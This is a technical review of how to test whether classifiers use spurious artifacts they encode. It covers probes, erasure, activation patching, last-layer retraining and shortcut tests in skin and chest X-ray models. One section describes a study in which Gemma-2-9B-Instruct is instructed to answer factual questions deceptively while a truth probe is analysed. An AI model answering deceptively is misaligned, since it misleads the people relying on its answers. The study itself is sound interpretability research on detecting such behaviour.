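For a yes-or-no artifact, mean projection and LEACE remove only one direction, which makes erasing a random direction too weak a control. In a representation with 512 coordinates, a random direction holds on average 1/512 of the variance, so erasing it will change almost nothing. The direction that encodes a ruler may hold far more. A fairer control would erase a direction that is unrelated to rulers but has as much variance.

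### Decodable tokens that do not drive the prediction

Huang and Chang used activation patching, which replaces activations instead of erasing them. The researcher runs the network on a source image and a target image, copies part of the source's activations into the same layer of the target run, and lets that run continue. If the network's output moves towards its output for the source image, the later layers use the information in the copied activations.

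Their 12-layer network counted black squares and rectangles that filled whole patches, so removing a shape emptied its tokens without changing any others. In early layers, copying a second shape's tokens into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying empty tokens over a shape had the opposite effect. One would expect this if those layers only record what is in each patch.

Copying a shape's token from the middle layers, where the count is hard to decode, moved the answer in the right direction but imprecisely. When the source had three shapes and the target only the rectangle, copying the rectangle's token raised the answer to 2, never 3. With four shapes in the source, it raised the answer to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (counting from zero) and had no effect at layers 9 to 11. In the last layers, copying the shape tokens had no effect even though the count is easy to decode from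 them, but copying the CLS token changed the answer.

The pattern held for 20 pairs of images. It is a reason to test the part of the representation that the head reads, because a ruler that is highly decodable from a last-layer patch token has no effect on the prediction if the head reads only the CLS token.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a probe's direction affect behaviour. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". A linear probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

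They split the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists, though chance would give about 2.

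Next, they subtracted sets of 16 features from the activations and counted how many answers flipped.

| What they removed | Share of answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contributed most to the probe's output when active | 17.6% |
| 16 features from both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features the model was most sensitive to | 5.4% |
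| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output more than removing the features from both rankings did, but it flipped half as many answers. The probe-aligned features also accounted for more of the activation (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%), so a smaller edit doesn't explain their smaller effect on answers. This comparison is more informative than the one with random features, because most random features are probably inactive on any given statement, so removing them changes little.

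The second row shows that the probe did contain useful information about behaviour. The simple ranking failed because it ignored how active each feature is. An engineer could make the same mistake by assuming that the head uses the channels with the largest weights in a ruler probe, when some of those channels hardly vary.

The evidence comes from one model, one layer and one autoencoder, whose reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the real activations. The effect was also mostly in one direction. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

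### Readable, faithful and used

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) distinguishes three properties of demographic information in Mistral-7B, a language model that researchers use to simulate survey respondents. The information is readable if a probe can recover a group's opinions from the activations. It is faithful if groups that answer surveys similarly also have similar representations. It is used if changing it changes the model's answers.

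Robbani compared distances between 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, with distances between their answers in Pew surveys. The rank correlation was up to 0.63 after correcting for having picked the best of more than a thousand locations. A probe on a single attention head was also 21–31% closer to the survey answers than the model's own answers were.

The predicted answers barely depended on the group. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the prediction towards the new group's real answers by about 0.004, compared with a total error of about 0.37. Robbani then patched all 32 attention heads of one layer at a time. This had the clearest effect for combinations of race and political ideology, whose representations were among the least faithful, with a correlation of 0.30. For age and party, whose representations were the most faithful, with a correlation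 of 0.63, no layer had an effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

The patching used only 12 pairs of groups for each type of identity, and the answers hardly respond to identity, so there was little effect to detect. Several layers may also carry the same information, so the others could still supply it when one is patched. Robbani's faithfulness results held up in a second model family, but the patching has not yet been repeated in one.

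### Erasing core features along with the artifact

If rulers are more common beside melanomas, an eraser fitted to rulers also removes some information about melanomas. In the earlier unbalanced example, 80% of the photographs with rulers and 20% of the others showed melanomas, and the average a1 of the two groups differed by 1.2. Any linear eraser that makes the group means equal must remove this difference. The corrected network's logit is 2·a1, so erasure lowers the average logit by 1.2 for photographs with rulers and raises it by 1.2 for the others. The engineer would wrongly conclude that the network uses rulers.

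Mean projection even creates a dependence on the ruler. Projecting out the difference between the means, (1.2, 4), makes the first coordinate 0.92·a1 − 0.28·a2 plus a constant, so a ruler now lowers the corrected head's logit by 2.2.

Balancing the classes, or averaging the within-class differences between the means, solves the problem here as it did for the CAV. Ravfogel and colleagues do something similar by training the classifier in each round of INLP on examples from one randomly chosen class. The SPLINCE method, which He and colleagues analyse, makes the group means equal while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label. On unbalanced data, however, the artifact stays decodable within at least one class after SPLINCE, as it does after other erasures that equalise only the overall means.

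Returning the ruler labels is also a weak check of the erasure's precision when the images are unbalanced. The ruler label then predicts melanoma, so a fine-tuned head could use it to replace lesion information that the erasure destroyed, and performance could recover even if the erasure was imprecise. This can't happen on balanced images, because the ruler label doesn't predict melanoma there.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures the damage more directly, using separate validation probes fit on data that the intervention did not use and in which the two properties are uncorrelated. One probe measures how completely the intervention changed its target property, and another measures how little it changed the other property. For the skin network, these would be a probe for rulers and one for melanomas.

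Canby and colleagues tested six interventions on BERT, using subject-verb agreement. None was reliable at every layer, and at every layer the methods that removed a property were less reliable than those that replaced it with the opposite value. They did not test mean projection or LEACE. Still, when an engineer has image pairs, changing a representation from "no ruler" to "ruler" is probably a better test than erasing the ruler signal from it.

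Even a selective method leaves some ambiguity. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that if erasing either of two properties has the same effect, the test can't show which one the model relied on.

### Representations the head has never received

A head may give strange outputs for an edited representation only because its training data contained nothing similar. P-ClArC caused this problem in the ruler example by setting a2 to 0 instead of its average. Davies and Khakzar recommend replacing a component with its average over reference inputs, as LEACE does by construction, since later parts of the network may rely on that average as a constant.

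It also helps to keep the edit small and to measure its size. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between BERT's representations before and after erasure was 0.89 to 0.95 for LEACE and 0.80 to 0.91 for mean projection, but only 0.31 and 0.37 for INLP on two of the three properties. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered every question with "True" or "False", and that removing the features from both rankings caused only a small KL divergence, 0.11 nats. An image classifier always outputs some class, so it cannot give an invalid answer, but an engineer can check whether erasure leaves the logits within the range they take on ordinary photographs.

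Activation patching copies activations from real images, so each copied part is realistic. The combination may still be new to the network, such as a token from a three-shape image surrounded by tokens from a one-shape image. Retraining the head on the edited representations, as Ravfogel and colleagues do when they want a fair classifier, would remove this problem, but the result would then apply to the new head, not the original one.

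### The same signal from another layer

Elazar and colleagues found that later layers of BERT could recover a property erased from an earlier layer. When they erased coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Their erasure method, INLP, removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers can use what remains to make the property linearly decodable again.

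*LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer in turn. This removes the signal even if it reappears in a later layer, but each edit may also remove core features.

Removing the artifact is often simpler in an image classifier, where the engineer can erase it from the whole representation just before a single linear layer. No other path leads to the output, so if the mean representation is the same with and without the artifact, the average logits are too. In a transformer, the engineer must edit every token that the later layers read, since an untouched token could carry the same signal.

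### Testing a corrected image classifier

None of these studies compared an image classifier before and after a correction, but the test suits that comparison well. If the correction changed only the head, the engineer can fit one eraser and apply it to both networks. Any difference in how their predictions change is then due to the head. For P-ClArC, the erasure has to come after the step that the method inserts, because that step cancels any earlier edit along the CAV. After full retraining, each network needs its own eraser.

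In a ResNet-18, a pooling step and one linear layer follow the last convolutional layer. The engineer can erase the artifact from the pooled activations. If this leaves the logits unchanged, the linear layer does not respond to the difference between the group means, and the artifact has no average effect on the logit in those images. It may still raise the logit for some images and lower it for others.

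A VGG-16 has two hidden layers after its last convolutional layer, so unchanged predictions would be weaker evidence that it ignores the artifact. In the earlier example of a head that responds to |a2|, with equal numbers of white and black rulers, the group means are equal, so mean projection and LEACE make no edit. The predictions therefore don't change, even though a ruler raises the logit by about 3.2. Before trusting a null result from such a network, the engineer should fit a nonlinear probe to the edited representation and, if it still detects the ruler, compare the logits of image pairs directly.

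If the logits change while the images are balanced and the validation probe for melanomas is unaffected, the head probably uses the ruler signal. The size of the change is harder to interpret with a nonlinear head, because erasing the signal from a photograph can have a different effect from placing a ruler beside the lesion.

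## Last-layer retraining and what it shows about core and spurious features

Last-layer retraining keeps the representation fixed and trains a new head, whereas erasure changes the representation and keeps the head. Retraining therefore shows what a different head could have predicted from the same activations. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced a correction based on this idea, called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). Its results are strong evidence that a network can learn the core feature well and still base its predictions on an artifact.

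### How Deep Feature Reweighting works

The method needs labels for both the task and the artifact on at least a small set of images. These labels divide the images into groups, such as the four formed by melanomas and harmless lesions with and without rulers. In a biased dataset, melanomas without rulers and harmless lesions with rulers are rare.

1. The engineer trains the network on the whole biased dataset in the ordinary way, minimising the average loss and ignoring the groups.
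2. The engineer freezes the representation and discards the final linear layer.
3. From images that the network did not train on, the engineer keeps all of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group.
4. The engineer runs these images through the frozen network, rescales each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, and fits a new linear head by logistic regression. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights sets many of them to exactly zero.
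5. The engineer repeats steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random samples and averages the ten heads.

The penalty matters because the balanced set is small. On Waterbirds, it has about 500 images for fitting 2,048 weights. Worst-group accuracy there was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it.

The images in step 3 should also be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues balanced a subset of the training images instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7%, compared with 88.3% on held-out images. They explain that the network has already fitted its few training images from the rare groups, so their activations differ from those of new images from the same groups.

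### Results on four benchmarks

Two of the benchmarks are image datasets, and the other two, MultiNLI and CivilComments, are text datasets. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" appear more often in contradictions. In CivilComments, a model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and toxic comments mention groups such as women or Muslims more often than other comments do. The image classifiers were ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, and the text classifiers were BERT models. The table gives accuracies in percent before and after retraining the last layer.

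| Dataset | Artifact | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments | Mention of a group | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it mostly reflects images on which the artifact helps. It fell on every dataset, as expected when a head relies less on an artifact that usually agrees with the label.

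Last-layer retraining leaves the representation of each image unchanged, so the whole gain comes from the new head. The representation must already have contained the information needed to classify the rare groups, in a form that a linear head could use.

However, the gain does not prove that the new head gives the artifact less weight, because a head also has a constant term. Only 1% of the CelebA training images show blond men, and 15% show blond people. Raising the constant for "blond" would classify more blond men correctly even if the weights stayed the same. To measure how much the network uses the artifact, one has to change the artifact and see how the output changes.

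### How much use remains

Kirichenko and colleagues ran such a test on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted one head to ordinary photographs and another to a mixture of ordinary photographs and photographs with random backgrounds. They then replaced the background of each test image in seven ways. The first head kept its original prediction in 87.5% of cases and the second in 93.1%, so retraining cut the number of changed predictions by almost half. On images with randomly combined objects and backgrounds, the share of predictions that matched the background instead of the object fell from 14.8% to 11.7%, so the retrained network still used backgrounds, though less than before.

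Balanced data can leave some use even when there are plenty of images. Suppose the ruler also shifts the coordinate that carries the core feature:

a1 = y + 2t + noise

a2 = 4t + noise

The label y, the ruler indicator t and the noise terms are as before. If all four groups are equally common, the head that best fits y by least squares gives a score proportional to 5·a1 − 2·a2. The negative weight on a2 cancels most of the ruler's effect on a1, but adding a ruler still raises 5·a1 − 2·a2 by 5 × 2 − 2 × 4 = 2. Changing the lesion from harmless to malignant raises it by 10.

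The head 2·a1 − a2 cancels the ruler completely but picks up relatively more noise from a2. It is right 81.4% of the time in every group. The refitted least-squares head uses the ruler a little and has less noise. It is right 86.7% of the time in two groups and 77.1% in the other two, which gives a slightly higher average of 81.9%. A nonzero weight on a2 is not evidence that a head uses the ruler, because cancelling the ruler requires one.

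### Core and spurious features in one representation

Further experiments on Waterbirds show that the same network uses both the bird and the background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a network trained on images where 95% of birds had the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when they put the same birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on balanced data reached 94.7% on the grey images.

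They also found that the logit for a whole image is close to the logit for the bird alone plus the logit for the background alone. The uncorrected ruler network is also additive, with logit a1 + a2 − 2. They got the same pattern when they swapped the task, making the background the target and the bird the artifact. With the bird and background always matching in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1%, but rose to 92.7% when the birds were removed from the test images.

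A harder test is to train without any examples from the rare groups. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the artifact then predicts the label perfectly. On CelebA it remains an imperfect predictor, because this removes only the blond men, and most of the women are not blond. The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for networks trained this way, before and after refitting the head. The refitting data was balanced and included the rare groups.

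| Dataset | Original head | Refitted head |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 21.7 | 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 66.0 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 8.4 | 66.5 |

The CivilComments network misclassified more than 90% of the comments in its worst group, but a last layer retrained on the same representation classified two thirds of them correctly.

Pretraining explains part of this result. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% on Waterbirds with a refitted head. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds from random weights, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%, perhaps because the dataset has fewer than 5,000 training images. CelebA is better evidence that biased training itself can teach the core feature, because refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0% in a network trained from random weights, while ImageNet features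 alone gave 73.1%.

The Dominoes datasets allow a stricter control. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, which is the artifact, and a harder image in the bottom half, which determines the label. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks on these images from random weights. When the halves matched in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new linear head could classify the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained without the artifact. When they always matched, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

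In that last case, even a high score for a new head is weak evidence that the network learned the core feature. As a baseline, the researchers trained a network only on the 0s and 1s and fitted a head to classify the bottom half. It reached 92.5% for 7 versus 9, 92.1% for coats versus dresses and 61.4% for cars versus trucks. The networks trained on both halves clearly beat this baseline only for the digits, where they reached 99%. For clothing and vehicles, refitting gave no sign that they had learned the core feature.

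### What group-robust training changes

Refitting the final layer can also show why other corrections work. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the whole network to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, so it needs group labels for every training image. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) tests whether its advantage over ordinary training comes from better core features or a better final layer. If it comes from the features, it should remain after refitting both networks' final layers on the same balanced data.

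Refitting the last layer mostly removed the advantage of group-robust training over ordinary training. On Waterbirds, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%. After refitting, ordinary training had 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no group-robust method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had refitted last layers. Refitting also did not improve the best group DRO networks, whose last layers were already nearly optimal, except on one satellite-image dataset where the test images came from later years than the training images.

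Other training choices also affected the original and refitted heads differently. On CelebA, training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest after it. Stopping training early helped some original heads considerably but made little difference to the refitted ones.

Izmailov and colleagues trained their classifiers end to end, so group DRO could have changed the representation in ways that this test does not detect. A new label head measures how well the core feature can be decoded, and it can perform equally well whether or not the representation still encodes the artifact.

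### How well the artifact can be decoded

Most studies of last-layer retraining fit only a label head. Measuring whether the representation encodes the artifact requires a second head that predicts the artifact from the same representation. Last-layer retraining keeps the representation frozen, so the result is the same before and after the correction.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) fitted both heads on balanced data. They report correlations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect for a balanced yes-or-no question. The table gives these as accuracies in percent, using (1 + c)/2 for a correlation of c.

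| Dataset | Head fitted to the core feature | Head fitted to the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| Dominoes | 90.2 | 100 |
| CelebA | 90.7 | 78.9 |

On Waterbirds, a linear head can predict the background about as well as the bird. Izmailov and colleagues got a similar result with their own artifact heads, which predicted the background with 91.4% worst-group accuracy. The CelebA figure is close to the 77.6% that Lu and Ji measured within each hair colour.

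Izmailov and colleagues also compared the artifact heads before and after training on the biased data. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode in many of their networks. They found no consistent trend on Waterbirds or the satellite images. Biased training can therefore make a network use an artifact without making it easier to decode, because pretraining has often made it decodable already.

Qiu and colleagues go further and argue that core and spurious features occupy separate subnetworks. For Waterbirds, they counted 135 neurons with large weights in the core head and 72 in the artifact head, with only 6 in both. But choosing 135 and 72 neurons at random out of 2,048 would give an overlap of about 5. The overlaps were 5 on Dominoes and 12 on CelebA, where chance would give about 3 and 10. The two heads clearly do not depend on the same few neurons, but these counts don't show that the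 network separates the features any more than chance would.

### Why the artifact survives training

Qiu and colleagues' synthetic data gives stronger evidence for separate subnetworks. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The core feature is the product of ten of these values and gives the label. The artifact is the product of four others and matches the label with probability λ. In a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, some neurons came to respond to the artifact's values and others to the core feature's values.

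With λ at 0.9, a head fitted to the artifact could still decode it accurately long after the network had learned the core feature. With λ around 0.6, the artifact faded from the representation as training continued. So an artifact that almost always matches the label is more likely to persist than one that matches it only slightly more often than chance.

The loss explains the difference. Suppose the core neurons add γc to the logit of the correct class on every image. The artifact neurons add γs when artifact and label match and subtract γs when they conflict. The average loss is

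−λ log φ(γc + γs) − (1 − λ) log φ(γc − γs)

where φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If λ = 0.9 and the network has learned nothing about the core feature, so that γc = 0, the loss is lowest at γs = log 9 = 2.20. If γc = 3, which already gives 95% confidence from the core feature alone, the best γs is still 1.17. Qiu and colleagues write that it approaches zero as γc grows without limit, but their formula gives ½ log(λ/(1 − λ)), which is 1.10 here. What does approach zero is the loss itself, and with it the pressure on the weights. At λ = 0.6 the limit is only 0.20, and on balanced data the best γs is 0 for every γc.

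Before refitting, the average last-layer weight was 1.53 for core neurons and 0.97 for artifact neurons. After refitting on balanced data, the averages were 0.57 and 0.01. This refitting left the hidden neurons unchanged but raised the ratio of core to artifact weight from 1.6 to 57. Refitting on the original biased data raised the ratio only to 3.6.

The derivation assumes that each neuron responds to only one feature, and in this dataset the two features depend on different inputs. But in a photograph, a ruler can cover part of the lesion, and a neuron that responds to straight edges may respond to both the ruler and the lesion.

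### When the core feature is too weak to recover

Refitting the last layer can only use what training has left in the representation. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) analyses a two-layer linear network to find when that is enough. The answer depends on core noise and spurious noise. Core noise is the part of the label that the core feature cannot explain, such as disagreement between dermatologists about the same lesion. Spurious noise is how loosely the artifact follows the recorded label.

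On the training data, the best predictor gives the core feature a share of the weight equal to

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

where η_core and η_spu are the standard deviations of the two kinds of noise. The artifact gets the rest. When the representation has too few coordinates to keep the two apart, the training mixes them in about this proportion, and a new head can only rescale the mixture.

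Suppose a single coordinate has to encode both the core signal u, which has variance 1, and the artifact. With core noise of 0.2 and spurious noise of 0.4, α is 0.16/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.8, so the coordinate is 0.8·u plus 0.2 times the artifact. On new data where the artifact no longer follows the label, it is noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. It then makes up 1% of the coordinate's variance, and the best prediction from rescaling the coordinate has 1.25 times the lowest possible squared error. If the two noise levels are swapped, α is 0.2, the artifact makes up 39% of the variance, and the error is 3.4 times the minimum.

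Ye and colleagues prove that if core noise is lower than spurious noise, the error after refitting the last layer approaches at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the minimum. If core noise is much higher, the error stays far above the minimum however long the network trains. In their experiments on Dominoes, which started from ImageNet weights, training improved the refitted accuracy when core noise was lower than spurious noise, but made the features worse than the pretrained ones when it was higher.

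Waterbirds is an easy case by this standard, since the bird determines the label exactly and the background doesn't match the label 5% of the time. Skin photographs may be harder. If dermatologists place a ruler beside nearly every lesion they record as melanoma, the ruler is more closely correlated with the recorded diagnosis than the lesion's appearance is.

Ye and colleagues' remedy, Freeze then Train, extracts some features without labels, for example by principal component analysis, and freezes them. Supervised training then adds the remaining features. Because this training cannot shift the frozen features towards the artifact, a head trained later can still use them. Ye and colleagues report that the method gained 4.5 percentage points when the feature noise was large.

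A well-fitted last layer can also fall short because the earlier layers mostly compute other features. ImageNet classifiers, for example, rely heavily on texture. On images whose shape and texture suggest different classes, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

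### Why an ordinary head prefers the artifact

Balanced data removes the reward for using an artifact, but the geometry of the representation can also favour it. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual penalty on the sum of the squared weights biases linear heads towards directions along which the activations vary a lot.

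In the ruler example, a ruler moves a2 by 4, while a change of diagnosis moves a1 by 2. To change the logit by 4, a head needs a weight of 1 on a2 or a weight of 2 on a1. The squared weights are 1 and 4, so the penalty for using the ruler is a quarter as large. The same preference appears without any penalty when gradient descent fits a head to linearly separable data, because the head converges in direction to the separating head with the smallest weights.

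Whitening removes this advantage. It rotates and rescales the activations so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and every direction has variance 1. DFR rescales each coordinate separately, which leaves the correlations in place, so some directions still vary much more than others.

Holstege and colleagues fitted heads to biased data with and without whitening. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed activations and by 23.6 points over activations rescaled one coordinate at a time. It also helped on CelebA, but on MultiNLI the difference was not statistically significant. When they added whitening to DFR, the gain was significant only on Waterbirds. They suggest that on the other datasets the balanced refit had already moved the head away from the high-variance directions.

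Whitening needs no artifact labels, but it relies on the artifact being a high-variance feature. Negation words may not have high variance, which would explain the MultiNLI result. A small ruler in the corner of a photograph might not have high variance either after a pooling layer averages over the image, and whitening could then make the ruler easier for the head to use.

Whitening can also change how much a linear head uses an artifact without changing whether the features encode it. If whitening discards no direction, it can be undone, so it preserves all the information in the features, and an unpenalised linear head can compute the same predictions from the original or whitened features. But whitening changes which of those predictions a penalised fit produces.

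### One head for the label and one for the artifact

The methods of Izmailov and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues can be combined into a simple test for a network that may rely on an artifact. An engineer freezes the representation before the final layer, collects held-out images with equal numbers from every group, and trains two linear heads on them, one to predict the label and one to predict the artifact. Because the groups are balanced, neither head can score well by predicting the other's target.

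The engineer should train both heads on the same images with the same penalty, then test them and the original head on a different set of balanced images.

| Label head | Artifact head | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The representation carries both features | Replace the head, and record that the artifact is still decodable |
| Accurate | Near chance | The core feature is available and the artifact is not linearly decodable | Replace the head if the original one does worse |
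| Poor | Accurate | The core feature is too weak for any linear head | Retrain earlier layers, or start from other pretrained weights |
| Poor | Near chance | The probing data is too small, or the representation suits neither task | Collect more images before drawing a conclusion |

Waterbirds falls in the first row. A Waterbirds network trained from random weights belongs in one of the last two rows because its label head is poor, at 53.9%.

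Whether a label head is poor depends on what the task allows. It can be usefully compared with a label head fitted on features from the network at its starting weights. If that head does better than the one on the trained network, training has damaged the core feature, as Ye and colleagues found with noisy labels. If the two do equally well, the core feature may come entirely from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues saw this with a larger network, ConvNext Large, where worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 94.0% before training on that dataset and 94.3% after.

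If a new label head is no better than the original, the original may already weight the features well, or the representation may lack the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, where the artifact was the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Refitting the head often failed to improve these networks, and the researchers concluded that the original heads already weighted the features correctly. The worst-group score alone cannot confirm that.

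The engineer needs the displacement δ from image pairs to measure how much the original or the new label head uses the artifact, because the accuracy of the two heads does not measure this. With a linear head, a ruler changes the logit by w·δ, where w holds the head's weights, so the engineer can compute the change for both label heads. In the example where the ruler shifts a1 by 2 and a2 by 4, the table would include an accurate label head, but every ruler would still change the refitted head's logit by 2, a fifth of the change that the lesion causes.

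## Encoding and use of patient characteristics in chest X-ray models

Researchers have measured both encoding and use of patient characteristics, such as age, sex and race, in the same trained chest X-ray networks. Nobody can paste a patient's age into an X-ray or cut it out, as an engineer can with a ruler, so use is harder to measure here. Age is also valid evidence for some diagnoses, so it is less clear how much of its use a correction should remove.

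### Reading age, sex and race from the activations

Gichoya and colleagues found in 2022 that a neural network can recognise a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, although radiologists can't. They also froze a network trained only to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its activations. The new layer succeeded even when race and disease were poorly correlated. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that such networks are at risk of using race in their diagnoses.

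In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) used the same data to question that step, because the disease layer may combine the activations differently from the new layer. Suppose that disease raises two activations, a1 and a2, by 1 each, while being male raises a1 by 1 and lowers a2 by 1. A disease layer that computes a1 + a2 gives men and women the same score, and a new layer that computes a1 − a2 detects sex whether or not the patient is ill. Glocker and colleagues consider such a network potentially safe. They are concerned about networks in which one combination of activations separates both the diseases and the patient groups.

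*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports without disease labels. The researchers fitted linear probes on 480 X-rays with equal numbers from each group. The AUC was 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for being aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for being Black. Three radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. CheXzero also wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy more often if they were female, young or Black. The researchers suggest that CheXzero's encoding of these characteristics could explain these errors, though the probes alone can't establish that it does.

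The evidence that a model encodes a patient characteristic depends on the probe. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) probed six models trained on images and text. In MedCLIP, the AUC for sex was 0.59 with a linear probe and 0.94 with a probe that had one hidden layer. In Biovil, the AUC for race was 0.45 with the linear probe and 0.70 with the nonlinear one. None of the two-dimensional plots of the activations showed visible separation by age, sex or race.

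Sourget and colleagues tested whether six models use an artifact, the chest drains that many patients with collapsed lungs have, by comparing performance on patients with and without drains. Five of the models detected collapsed lungs better when the patients had drains, and the sixth performed near chance. This suggests that the five models use the drains, but the two groups of patients may also have differed in how visible the collapse was.

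### Strengthening and weakening the encoding

Testing whether a network uses a feature requires changing that feature and leaving everything else alone. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, explain why this is difficult for sex, which affects torso shape, tissue, organ size and the way some diseases look. A "male version" of a woman's X-ray could change all of these or only some, and someone has to decide which differences the network may respond to. Researchers have therefore changed the training or the activations instead of the image.

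Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained networks with a shared feature extractor and two heads, one for a disease and one for the patient's age. They multiplied the gradient from the age head by a chosen factor before it updated the extractor. A positive factor trains the extractor to encode age more strongly, a negative factor trains it to encode age less, and a factor of zero gives an ordinary disease classifier. They used 25 factors with five random seeds each, for a total of 125 networks per task.

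They then froze each extractor and trained a new linear layer to predict age. The smaller this layer's average error, the more strongly the network encodes age. On X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the average error was 6.4 years for a network trained directly on age and 13.6 years when guessing the average age for everyone. Ordinary classifiers for effusion (fluid around the lungs) gave an error of 11.9 years, so they encoded some age information but not much. The altered networks covered most of the range between 6.4 and 13.6 years.

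Brown and colleagues also measured unfairness. They fitted a logistic curve to the network's yes-or-no predictions as a function of age, separately for patients with and without the condition, and averaged the absolute slopes of the two curves. A value of zero means that the error rates don't rise or fall steadily with age, and they interpret 0.01 as a change in performance of about 10.5% per decade of age. They conclude that the training produces a shortcut if unfairness rises with the strength of the encoding across the 125 networks.

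To check the test, they also trained on versions of the NIH data with some patients removed to widen or eliminate the age gap between people with and without effusion. The table gives the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness, signed so that a positive value means stronger encoding goes with more unfairness.

| Task | Attribute | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
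|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, gap widened | Age | 11.2 years | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, gap removed | Age | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | – | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne, skin photographs | Age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion results follow the age gap, as they should if the test works. Among networks that encode age equally well, with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on the balanced data had an average disparity of 1.6% per decade, and those trained on the widened gap had one of 47%. An auditor with only the probe results could not have told these two groups apart.

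For the enlarged heart, some of the altered networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate, so they are candidates for a correction. When the age gap in the effusion data was widened, weakening the encoding roughly halved the unfairness and slightly reduced accuracy. Removing the age gap from the data made the networks fairer without reducing accuracy (the AUC was 0.883, compared with 0.882 on the original data).

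The acne result is better described as undecided. The network encoded age well and was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no significant link between the two and looked for other causes, such as acne that looks different in older people. However, the correlation was 0.18, close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, and the difference is smaller than the sampling error of either figure.

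The test also can't evaluate an existing network. It requires training 125 new ones, and its result applies to the data and training method. It doesn't measure the size of the shortcut's effect, and it becomes unreliable if changing the gradient factor doesn't vary the encoding over a wide range.

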